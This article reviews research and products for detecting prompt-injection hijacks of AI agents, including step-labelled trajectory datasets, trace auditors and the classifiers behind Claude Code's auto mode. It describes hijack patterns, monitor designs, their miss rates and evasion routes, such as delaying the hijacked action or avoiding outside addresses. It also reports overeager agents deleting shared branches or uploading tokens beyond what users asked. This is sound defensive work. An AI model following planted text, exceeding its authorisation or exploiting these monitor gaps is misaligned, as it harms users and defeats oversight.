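An investigator can use an agent's log to work out which document led to which action, but the log doesn't mark the result that contained planted text or the later actions that served the attacker. In September 2026, Pinjari and Saint-Germain published two papers on finding these steps automatically. AgentDrift is a dataset of agent trajectories with a label on every step, and DriftNet is a small model they trained on it to label new logs. Unlike TaskTracker, DriftNet doesn't need the agent's activations.

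### A label for every step

Each step in AgentDrift consists of the agent's stated reasoning, the tool it calls, the arguments it passes and the result it gets back. There are four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Benign (B) | The step serves the user's task |
| Injection point (I) | The result contains planted text that the agent goes on to follow |
| Hijacked (H) | The action serves the attacker |
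| Failed injection (F) | The result contains planted text that the agent refuses to follow |

The dataset has 12,536 trajectories and 71,024 steps, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. In one banking example, the user wants to apply for a loan and check the fees. The agent looks up the credit score and the account balance, and both steps are benign. The fee lookup is the injection point, because it returns the fees along with a made-up policy about sending customer information to an outside address. In the next step, a hijacked one, the agent registers that address as a payment beneficiary.

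The 5,536 successful attacks follow three patterns:

| Pattern | Trajectories | Typical labels | What the agent does after reading the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 3,136 | B B I H H H | Works for the attacker until the end |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | B I H H B B | Complies for one or two steps, then notices and returns to the user's task |
| Delayed execution | 900 | B I B H B | Continues the user's task, takes one hijacked action, then resumes |

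After a full hijack, an operator can undo everything that follows the injection point. Undoing everything after that point in a partial hijack or a delayed execution would also undo legitimate work. These two patterns are harder to notice because the agent ends by doing what the user asked.

### Resisted attacks and harmless lookalikes

If the dataset contained only successful attacks and ordinary work, a detector could score well just by recognising planted text. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore added 1,500 trajectories in which the agent reads planted text and refuses to follow it. To classify these correctly, a detector has to check, as MELON does, whether the agent follows the text.

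Another 1,500 trajectories are harmless but resemble attacks. In one, a user asks the agent to summarise an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. The thread includes a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. The audit address belongs to the user's company, and every action fits the task.

These additions make keyword searches nearly useless. At least one of 26 suspicious words or phrases appears in 97% of the lookalikes and 95% of the resisted attacks, but in only 71% of the successful attacks. At least one also appears in 24% of the 4,000 ordinary trajectories.

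The lookalikes are a weaker test of a detector that checks recipients, because only about 10% involve an address outside the user's organisation. A user asking the assistant to send the invoices to an outside accountant would be a harder case. Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to add such cases to a later version.

### One model wrote all the trajectories

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote each trajectory in a single response, including the tool results, the agent's reasoning and the labels, so no agent carried out any of these tasks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave the model a task, a fictional user with three or four contacts, and rules for the pattern they wanted. A program then rejected trajectories that broke the labelling rules or used tools that weren't available for that type of work.

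This makes labelling easy, because the model writes each trajectory to fit its labels, but it also makes the attacks very similar. When writing full hijacks for banking, the model repeatedly had the agent forward or send emails, although the banking agent has no tool for either. The program rejected 2,160 of these hijacks, about nine in ten of them for that reason, and accepted only 256. Pinjari and Saint-Germain requested six kinds of attack, from stealing data to causing direct damage, but about half the trajectories of each kind involved an outside address.

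They then had the same model review the finished trajectories. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 lookalikes because they contained suspicious content, which is the mistake the lookalikes are meant to expose. It also rejected 96% of the full hijacks, often for errors in label order that did not exist. Pinjari and Saint-Germain disregarded these verdicts and checked 1,200 trajectories by hand. Every label was correct in 99.6% of them.

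The paper concludes that a language model judging such trajectories measures how suspicious the text looks. The evidence for this general claim is weak, because it comes from one open model using one set of checklists.

### How DriftNet labels a trajectory

DriftNet first turns each step into numbers. It writes the tool, reasoning, arguments and result as one line of text, and an existing text encoder converts this line into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. DriftNet then adds four features, all computed from the arguments:

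- whether they contain an email address
- whether they contain an outside email address
- a scaled measure of the outside email addresses
- whether they contain an outside web address

An email address is outside if its domain (the part after the @) doesn't match the user's or any contact's.

The text of a step can't show whether a recipient is a colleague or a stranger, so these features supply that information. They describe what the agent did, not what it read, so in the loan example all four are 0 at the fee lookup, even though the result contains the attacker's address. At the next step, when the agent registers the address, they are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0.

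A small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, then processes the whole trajectory. Each step can draw on every other step, earlier or later. For each step *t*, the network produces a list of 256 numbers, h_t, and DriftNet computes two outputs from these lists:

P(hijacked trajectory) = σ(f((h_1 + … + h_T) / T))

P(label of step t) = softmax(g(h_t))

Here *T* is the number of steps, and *f* and *g* are small networks. The function σ turns a score into a probability, and softmax turns four scores into four probabilities that add up to 1. The first output classifies the whole trajectory, and the second gives each step its most probable label.

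DriftNet needs the later steps because the same planted text counts as an injection point if the agent later follows it and a failed injection if the agent refuses. DriftNet is therefore better suited to finished logs than to live monitoring. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on a log as it grows, but they haven't tested this. Each step also includes the tool's result, so DriftNet in its present form would see an action only after it had taken effect.

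DriftNet has 1.8 million trained parameters, not counting the text encoder. Failed injections make up only 2% of steps, so during training an error on one of them counts about 35 times as much as an error on a benign step.

### Measuring whether the labels are in the right place

A detector can get most step labels right and still miss the step that matters. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore use two stricter measures on successful attacks. The first is exact match, which is 1 if the predicted injection point is exactly the true one and 0 otherwise. The second is the overlap between the hijacked steps that DriftNet predicts, Ĥ, and the true ones, H:

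IoU = |Ĥ ∩ H| / |Ĥ ∪ H|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". It divides the number of steps in both sets by the number in either.

Suppose the invoice assistant is partially hijacked, and a detector labels its log as follows:

| Step | Action | True label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folder | B | B |
| 2 | Open an ordinary invoice | B | B |
| 3 | Open the invoice with the planted text | I | I |
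| 4 | Email the invoice file to the outside address | H | B |
| 5 | Add that address to the user's contacts | H | H |
| 6 | Write the summary | B | B |

The predicted injection point is correct, so exact match is 1. The true hijacked steps are 4 and 5, but the detector found only step 5. The two sets share one step out of two in total, so the overlap is 1/2. Five of the six labels are right, but an operator who relied on them would delete the new contact without learning that the file had left the company.

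### Results on the test set

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 trajectories whose task templates did not appear in the training data. They tried 20 configurations on separate validation data, found little difference in their scores, and ran the best one once on the test set.

DriftNet flagged 763 of the 775 successful attacks and 14 of the 947 other trajectories. This gives a recall of 98.5% and a precision of 98.2%. The F1 score combines the two:

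F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.983

DriftNet found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacks, and the average overlap for hijacked steps was 0.979. For comparison, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a deliberately simple baseline on the same data, a logistic regression on six features of the whole trajectory, such as its length, the number of outside recipients and the number of suspicious words.

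| Type of trajectory | Number in test | Baseline flags | DriftNet flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary work | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless lookalike | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The baseline catches most full hijacks but misses most attacks in which only one or two steps go wrong. DriftNet catches nearly all of these and raises fewer false alarms.

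Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute the improvement to reading the steps in sequence. However, DriftNet also reads the agent's reasoning, which the baseline uses only to count suspicious words. The rules for writing the data required a partially hijacked agent to say what had been wrong when it returned to the user's task. A detector could recognise those admissions without using the order of the steps. Giving the baseline DriftNet's text encodings, but not the order of the steps, would show how much the sequence contributes.

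The perfect result on resisted attacks has a similar weakness. The agent in the dataset always explains its refusal. These explanations average 54 words, while the average piece of reasoning in the dataset is about a dozen. A real agent may ignore planted text without comment, and its log may not include its reasoning.

Attacks made up 45% of the test set. If only one trajectory in 1,000 contained a successful attack, DriftNet would raise about 98 correct alarms and 1,480 false ones per 100,000 trajectories, so about one alarm in 16 would be correct. A security team could still use the alarms to choose which logs to examine, since reading a log doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

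### Shortcuts in the data

Many of the answers can be guessed from the fictional users alone. In banking, web, coding and medical work, most user records, which include the user's company and contacts, appear in only one type of trajectory, such as partial hijacks, because the generation jobs for different types ran at the same time and often created their own sets of users. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured the effect with a program that finds the same record in the training data and predicts the most common outcome for it. Without using any of the agent's actions, the program correctly predicted whether a trajectory was a successful attack 86% of the time. Its accuracy was 87% on the test set they used for DriftNet, where always answering "no attack" would be right 55% of the time.

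The text of the steps contains names and addresses that can reveal who the user is, although DriftNet's four recipient features don't. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that these details may have improved the verdicts on whole trajectories, but argue that they can't explain the step labels, because the user's identity doesn't determine where in the trajectory an attack enters.

In the four affected domains of this dataset, the attack pattern can usually be predicted from the user record, and the pattern almost determines the injection point. The planted text arrives at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks and at step 2 in nearly all partial hijacks and delayed executions. A program given only the pattern could always guess the usual step and find the exact injection point in about 95% of the successful attacks, slightly below DriftNet's 98.7%.

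The email trajectories are the best evidence that DriftNet doesn't depend on recognising users. All 47 email users appear in every type of trajectory, and the lookup program was only 48% accurate on email. DriftNet still caught 98.7% of the email attacks and flagged 0.5% of the other email trajectories. These results are stronger evidence for DriftNet's verdicts than for its step labels, because planted text arrives at predictable steps in email too.

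Wording is another possible shortcut, since 29% of the planted texts name an address at the same fictional domain. In the dataset paper, Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend hiding such details during testing, and either replacing names with placeholders or keeping the test users out of the training data. Their DriftNet test neither replaced the names nor kept the test users out, and they list both as the next step.

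### The 26 errors

Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 12 missed attacks and all 14 false alarms. Eight of the misses were delayed executions, three were partial hijacks and one was a full hijack. In 11 of the 12, the hijacked action stayed within the user's own systems, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, so the recipient features had nothing to detect.

In nine of the misses, the step labelled as the injection point contained no legible instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain reasonably blame the dataset for these, since a detector can't find an instruction that isn't there. But these nine cases alone make up 1.2% of the 775 attacks, about three times the error rate from the manual check. The attacks that DriftNet caught may include more such cases, where it must have relied on something other than the planted instruction.

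Twelve of the false alarms came from coding and web browsing. Web agents routinely visit sites outside the user's organisation, which sets off one of the four features. An assistant that emails customers or suppliers all day would have the same problem with their addresses.

Changing the detection threshold would fix few of these errors. DriftNet gave 11 of the missed attacks a probability of 11% or less and 12 of the false alarms a probability above 99%. These probabilities are therefore not a reliable measure of how certain an alarm is.

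The results also provide little evidence about real agents. The trajectories have only 3 to 11 steps, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not test DriftNet on real logs or against attackers who knew about it. The misses suggest that such an attacker might try waiting a few steps and avoiding outside addresses.

### Other ways to judge a trajectory

Most earlier detectors give one verdict for a whole trajectory. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, labels each completed trajectory safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that even leading models reach an F1 of only 76.7% on this kind of task, and contrast this with DriftNet's much smaller size. They concede that the datasets differ, and a judge's score can depend heavily on the dataset. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on three sets of trajectories,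 and its F1 was 70% on *ATBench* but 91% and 92% on the other two. DriftNet's 98.3% on its own dataset therefore doesn't show that it is a better judge than a large model.

StepGuard is a detector built on a model with 4 billion parameters. It can check an action before the agent takes it or audit a finished log. It reports separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the agent behaved unsafely, so it can show that an agent resisted an attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain are therefore not quite right to describe it as working only on live agents and unable to represent a resisted attack. Unlike DriftNet, StepGuard does not label every step.

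Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard on running agents, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not do with DriftNet. StepGuard reduced attack success by 77% on average, to 1.2% on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. These tests did not include adaptive attackers either.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need examples of attacks. It uses logs of normal work to extract the usual order of tool calls and the conditions under which each call makes sense. For example, a clinic's assistant should record a patient's symptoms before it recommends a department, and it shouldn't send someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. TraceAegis flags any trajectory that breaks these rules. With the best language models, its F1 was about 0.96 for a clinic assistant and 0.94 for a purchasing assistant.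 In a security exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 trajectories that testers had deliberately disrupted.

It also needs less information than DriftNet, because it uses only the tool calls and their results. Liu and colleagues chose this design because companies often can't obtain an agent's reasoning. But the agents in their tests followed fairly fixed procedures. A general office assistant may do something new every day, which makes it much harder to define a normal order.

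None of these scores shows whether an alarm came at the right moment. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 9,429 coding-agent trajectories. In the harmful ones, the agent misbehaves without any planted text, and a label marks the first harmful step. Its early intervention rate is the share of detected cases in which the first alarm comes at that step or within the next three.

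A set of 847 pattern rules caught 86% of the harmful trajectories in the test, but its early intervention rate was only 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 expected from picking a step at random. On average, the rules triggered five steps before anything had gone wrong, because they matched harmless code. They also flagged 78% of the clean trajectories. A language model that judged each step in context had an early intervention rate of 0.89, a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5.6%.

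Felicia and colleagues' result shows why a detector of hijacked agents needs step-level measures too, although they did not test prompt injection. A verdict on the whole trajectory counts as correct even if the detector was reacting to an unrelated step.

### Working backwards from a known bad action

After an attack, an operator can use step labels to reverse some of the hijacked actions and remove the planted text before another agent reads it. An investigation may also begin without a detector, when somebody notices a missing file or a strange payment.

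*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Planted text on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key for the repository and, after some more steps of the user's task, clear its own working memory. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory can trace the attack back to the key, revoke it, and check what the attacker did with the repository.

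AgentTracer does this tracing automatically. The auditor supplies the bad action, and AgentTracer finds it in the log along with the user request that came before it. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each tool call to the content that prompted it, and marks the calls that the user's request did not authorise. Then it follows the marked calls back until it reaches outside content, which it reports as the source.

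Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks from AgentDyn and InjecAgent, which they mixed with 9,000 tool calls from normal work. It found the exact entry point in 94% of 600 attacks. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point in 94%, while Codex, a general coding agent that searched the raw logs, found it in 70%. AgentTracer also recovered 88% of the attackers' steps, compared with 46% for Codex.

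These logs come from agents that actually followed planted instructions, so this is a more realistic test than DriftNet's. But it is easier in one respect, because the auditor has already identified a harmful action, whereas DriftNet has to detect whether anything went wrong. DriftNet could flag suspicious logs for AgentTracer to investigate.

AgentTracer also relies on the agent's reasoning. When Yao and colleagues replaced its reasoning-based links with the order of the calls, its accuracy at finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%.

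Even a correct entry point in the log may be too general to act on. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a research report containing false information. Its log was enough to rule out web pages and a simple model error, leaving the user's document collection as the likely source. But the log didn't record which document the agent had loaded, and the collection might contain hundreds.

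The analyst then had to search the program's code for the function call that brought in the false information. The log narrowed the search to 1,518 candidates. Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin that groups the code by the type of information source it handles, so an analyst can search only the part that loads documents. Analysts using Origin identified the correct call in all eight incidents they studied, across five applications. Origin is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the main steps, not for agents that choose each step themselves.

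If the application logged the details of that call, the analyst can tell the user which file to delete. If it didn't, the analyst can at least tell the developers where to add a log entry so that the next investigation can identify the file.

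## Claude Code's auto mode and other monitors in use

Tracing an attack through a log helps only after the damage is done, and a coding agent can do damage that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. Anthropic therefore built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests, and the company worried that many users had stopped reading them. Users could avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, which must be reconfigured for each new capability, or by turning the requests off, which left them with no protection.

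Auto mode is a third option, in which classifiers make most of these decisions for the user. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and to all users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

Claude Code's auto mode addresses other dangers besides prompt injection. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. These agents were overeager, meaning they tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted, and no attacker was involved. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly on such cases and on honest mistakes, because it had real examples of them, but the classifier should block a dangerous action whatever the cause.

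### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent opens a help file that came with downloaded code, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside web address.

The agent can open the file without a check, because reading a file changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder, since the developer can review and reverse those edits. But before the agent receives the contents of the help file, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans them. If they look like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat them with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for. The agent still gets the file, so a false alarm does little harm, but the agent may still follow the planted text despite the warning.

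If it does, its next step is a command that sends the passwords. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the second check, the action classifier, which is a language model with a long prompt of rules. At launch this was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works in two stages:

1. It answers yes or no to whether it should block the call, in a single token and without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs.
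2. If the answer is yes, the model gets the same text again and reasons about the call before deciding.

Most calls pass the first stage, so auto mode only occasionally runs the slower reasoning. The classifier has to judge a command by what it would do, regardless of how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers what the script does. It treats several commands joined together as one action.

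Here the classifier should block the command. The agent gets the refusal as a tool result, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. It can then go back to fixing the test, whereas MELON would have ended the run.

### Keeping the agent's words from the classifier

The action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that text planted in them can't mislead the classifier. In the example, the classifier doesn't see the help file, but it doesn't need to, because fixing a test doesn't require sending passwords to a stranger.

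Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. This also matters for injection, because a hijacked agent might repeat the attacker's justification in its own words, and the classifier would otherwise read it even with the tool results removed.

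The company also tried giving the classifier different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it do worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and presents events as the agent sees them. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up. Planted text that changes one detail of a legitimate action is harder to detect for the same reason. Kairos and SARA address this by tracing values back to their sources, but that requires a record of the tool results.

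Anthropic has since given the classifier somewhat more information. In the version that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes, the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. That file may have come with somebody else's project, so it deserves only as much trust as its author. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any unsaved work and gives the classifier the result.

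### What counts as inside

To detect a leak, the classifier needs information about which destinations belong to the user. Anthropic calls the line between these and all other destinations a trust boundary, though it concerns where data may go more than whose instructions count. By default, the classifier treats only the agent's working folder and the remote copies of the project already connected when the session started as trusted. Remote copies that the agent connects later count as external, as does the rest of the company's infrastructure until somebody lists it as trusted.

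Users write these entries as descriptions of their systems in ordinary sentences. They can also change the rules, which Anthropic ranks by precedence. Hard rules block an action even if the user has requested it, and the built-in hard rule covers sending data outside the boundary. Soft rules block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, a user can authorise a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, by saying "force-push this branch" but not by saying "clean up the repo".

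The classifier ignores auto mode settings stored in the project's own files, since a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will then block matching actions. The classifier rereads the limit from the conversation record at each check instead of storing it as a rule. The limit is therefore lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening the record of a long session. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule, which works without the classifier.

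### Subagents and repeated denials

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, another agent with its own session. In that session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so even an instruction the user would never have given looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction before the subagent starts, while the user's real request is still visible. It then checks each of the subagent's actions under the usual rules. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work, because the subagent may have read planted text during the task. If something looks wrong, the first agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a security warning at the top.

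Auto mode also counts denials over the session. In the March design, three denials in a row or 20 in total stopped the agent and called in the user. If the agent was running unattended, Claude Code ended the process instead. This is cruder than Corll's formula for combining message scores, but it counts actions the agent attempted, which are harder to dismiss as innocent than suspicious wording.

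The two limits give very different protection. Suppose a hijacked agent keeps trying to leak data and each attempt has an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, which is the classifier's miss rate on synthetic leaks. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.943^3, or about 16%, for three attempts and about 69% for 20. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier will tend to classify similar commands the same way, so both figures are probably too high for an agent that repeats itself.

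Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. When either limit is reached, auto mode now pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who can resume auto mode by approving the action. In an unattended run with no way to ask, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. That is a good reason not to end a legitimate overnight job, but the count of blocks no longer stops a hijacked agent that nobody is watching.

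### The error rates from March

Anthropic tested the action classifier on three sets of tool calls:

| Test set | Error measured | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

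The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

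The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because it can only include cases where Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session and somebody noticed.

None of the three sets measures prompt injection directly. The 10,000 calls are ordinary work, and in the 52 overeager cases the agent overstepped without an attacker. The synthetic leaks come closest, because a classifier that can't see what prompted a leak should treat a hijacked agent's leak like any other. But hijacked agents can do harm in other ways, such as deleting files, and the test leaves out the input probe and the agent's ability to resist.

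### From one call to a whole session

A false positive rate of 0.4% per call sounds negligible, but a long coding session may contain hundreds of calls. If 200 calls reach the classifier and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. This would make auto mode unusable if each false block ended the session. Because the agent can continue, a false block usually costs one retry.

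About 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even if all those denials were wrong, independent errors at 0.4% per call would produce that share in sessions of only about 26 checked calls. Either few of Gusto's sessions come near 200 such calls, or its false positive rate differs from Anthropic's, or the false blocks cluster in a small number of sessions.

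Some mistaken blocks very likely cluster, because a company server missing from the list of trusted destinations can cause a block every time the agent uses it. If errors were independent, the chance that three given harmless calls in a row would all be blocked would be about one in 16 million (0.004^3). When a legitimate session reaches the limit of three, the blocks therefore almost certainly have a single cause that the user can fix.

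### Human approval as the comparison

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and later for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. It argued that the classifier catches more than people do. By then users were approving 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Many users also no longer saw the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

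Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people catch a dangerous command. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

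The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the conditions favoured the classifier. The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked in the study, which matters because a reviewer can always catch more harmful commands by blocking more commands overall.

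The results suggest that a tired human reviewer would add little to the classifier. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Sending every action to both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

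### Tests with planted instructions

Anthropic measured injection directly for the system card of Claude Opus 5, the document on safety testing that accompanied the model in July 2026. The coding test used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which had practised on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. It tested the input probes without the action classifier. In the browser test, professional attackers' texts got ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and the safeguard was auto mode as a whole. The agents were running in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. These are the results with the models' extended thinking turned on:

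| Test | Model | Attempts that succeed, no safeguards | Attempts that succeed, safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes only | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, probes only | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, probes only | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
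| Browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The browser results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are the best evidence for auto mode, because those models often followed the planted text without added protection. The test doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't state whether attackers could revise a text after auto mode had blocked it. Attackers who could make such revisions defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

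The probes alone were less effective. They cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by about two thirds but hardly changed the rate for Mythos 5, where the small rise in broken scenarios is probably due to chance.

In the coding figures, the attack success rate also depends on the unit of measurement, as the false block rate does. Without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios, or about a third. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about two thirds of the scenarios. The successes were concentrated in some scenarios, so a user whose task resembles one of those is at much greater risk than the average suggests.

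A second test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, used 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and nobody adapted them to auto mode. In the same test, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, when it had full access, and 5.83% succeeded in its own Auto-review mode. OpenAI soon released a new version of Auto-review, which may do better.

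Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes generalise beyond the examples Anthropic had received.

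Later in August, an outside security tester got past auto mode, according to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*.

### OpenAI's check against the user's request

OpenAI offers a similar check to developers who build their own agents, as part of a toolkit called Guardrails. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a language model that checks each tool call against the user's goal before the call runs, then checks the returned data against the same goal. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money to somebody, the first check should stop the transfer. If the weather tool returns the user's bank balance along with the temperature, the second check should stop that data.

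Each verdict comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the example configuration sets the threshold for stopping the agent at 0.7. The check doesn't flag actions that reasonably help with the user's goal, even clumsy ones. Unlike Anthropic's action classifier, this model reads tool results, so it can detect data that doesn't belong there, but it is also exposed to any text an attacker has planted in them.

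OpenAI does publish error rates. They come from 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, half of which contain a misaligned action or result:

| Model doing the check | ROC AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% | 4.0 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9990 | 99.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 98.6% | 1.5 seconds |
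| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 0% | 1.2 seconds |

Despite GPT-4.1-nano's ROC AUC of 0.94, any threshold at which it catches an attack also flags more than 1% of the harmless cases.

The default model's 98.6% is hard to compare with Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's example of a misaligned action is an agent that looks up the user's bank accounts when asked to schedule a meeting, which is easy to spot. An email to the wrong recipient, in a task that does involve email, would be a better test. OpenAI says the records contain unrelated calls, harmful operations and leaked data, which an injection could cause, but it doesn't report how many involved planted text. It also doesn't test attackers who know about the check.

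A false positive rate of 1% is also high for an agent that makes many calls. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 calls, about 87% of harmless sessions would have at least one false alarm, counting only the first of the two checks. OpenAI doesn't give the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.7, so a developer would have to measure it. At the default model's median speed, two checks per call would also add about ten minutes to a session of 200 calls.

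### Google's audit of agent traces

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which entered private preview in September 2026, examines the record of an agent's actions. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as an oversight and audit layer for agents on Google's enterprise platform. It covers indirect prompt injection as one form of tool misuse, along with agents that abuse their privileges, abandon their assigned role or get stuck in loops.

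Like Anthropic's classifier, Google's monitor works in two passes, the second using more compute than the first. The first pass scans all traffic for statistical anomalies, and a language model then analyses the unusual sessions in depth. In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to list 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling its listing tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Each call is permitted and none produces an error, so a check on single calls would miss the pattern, which shows up only over the session.

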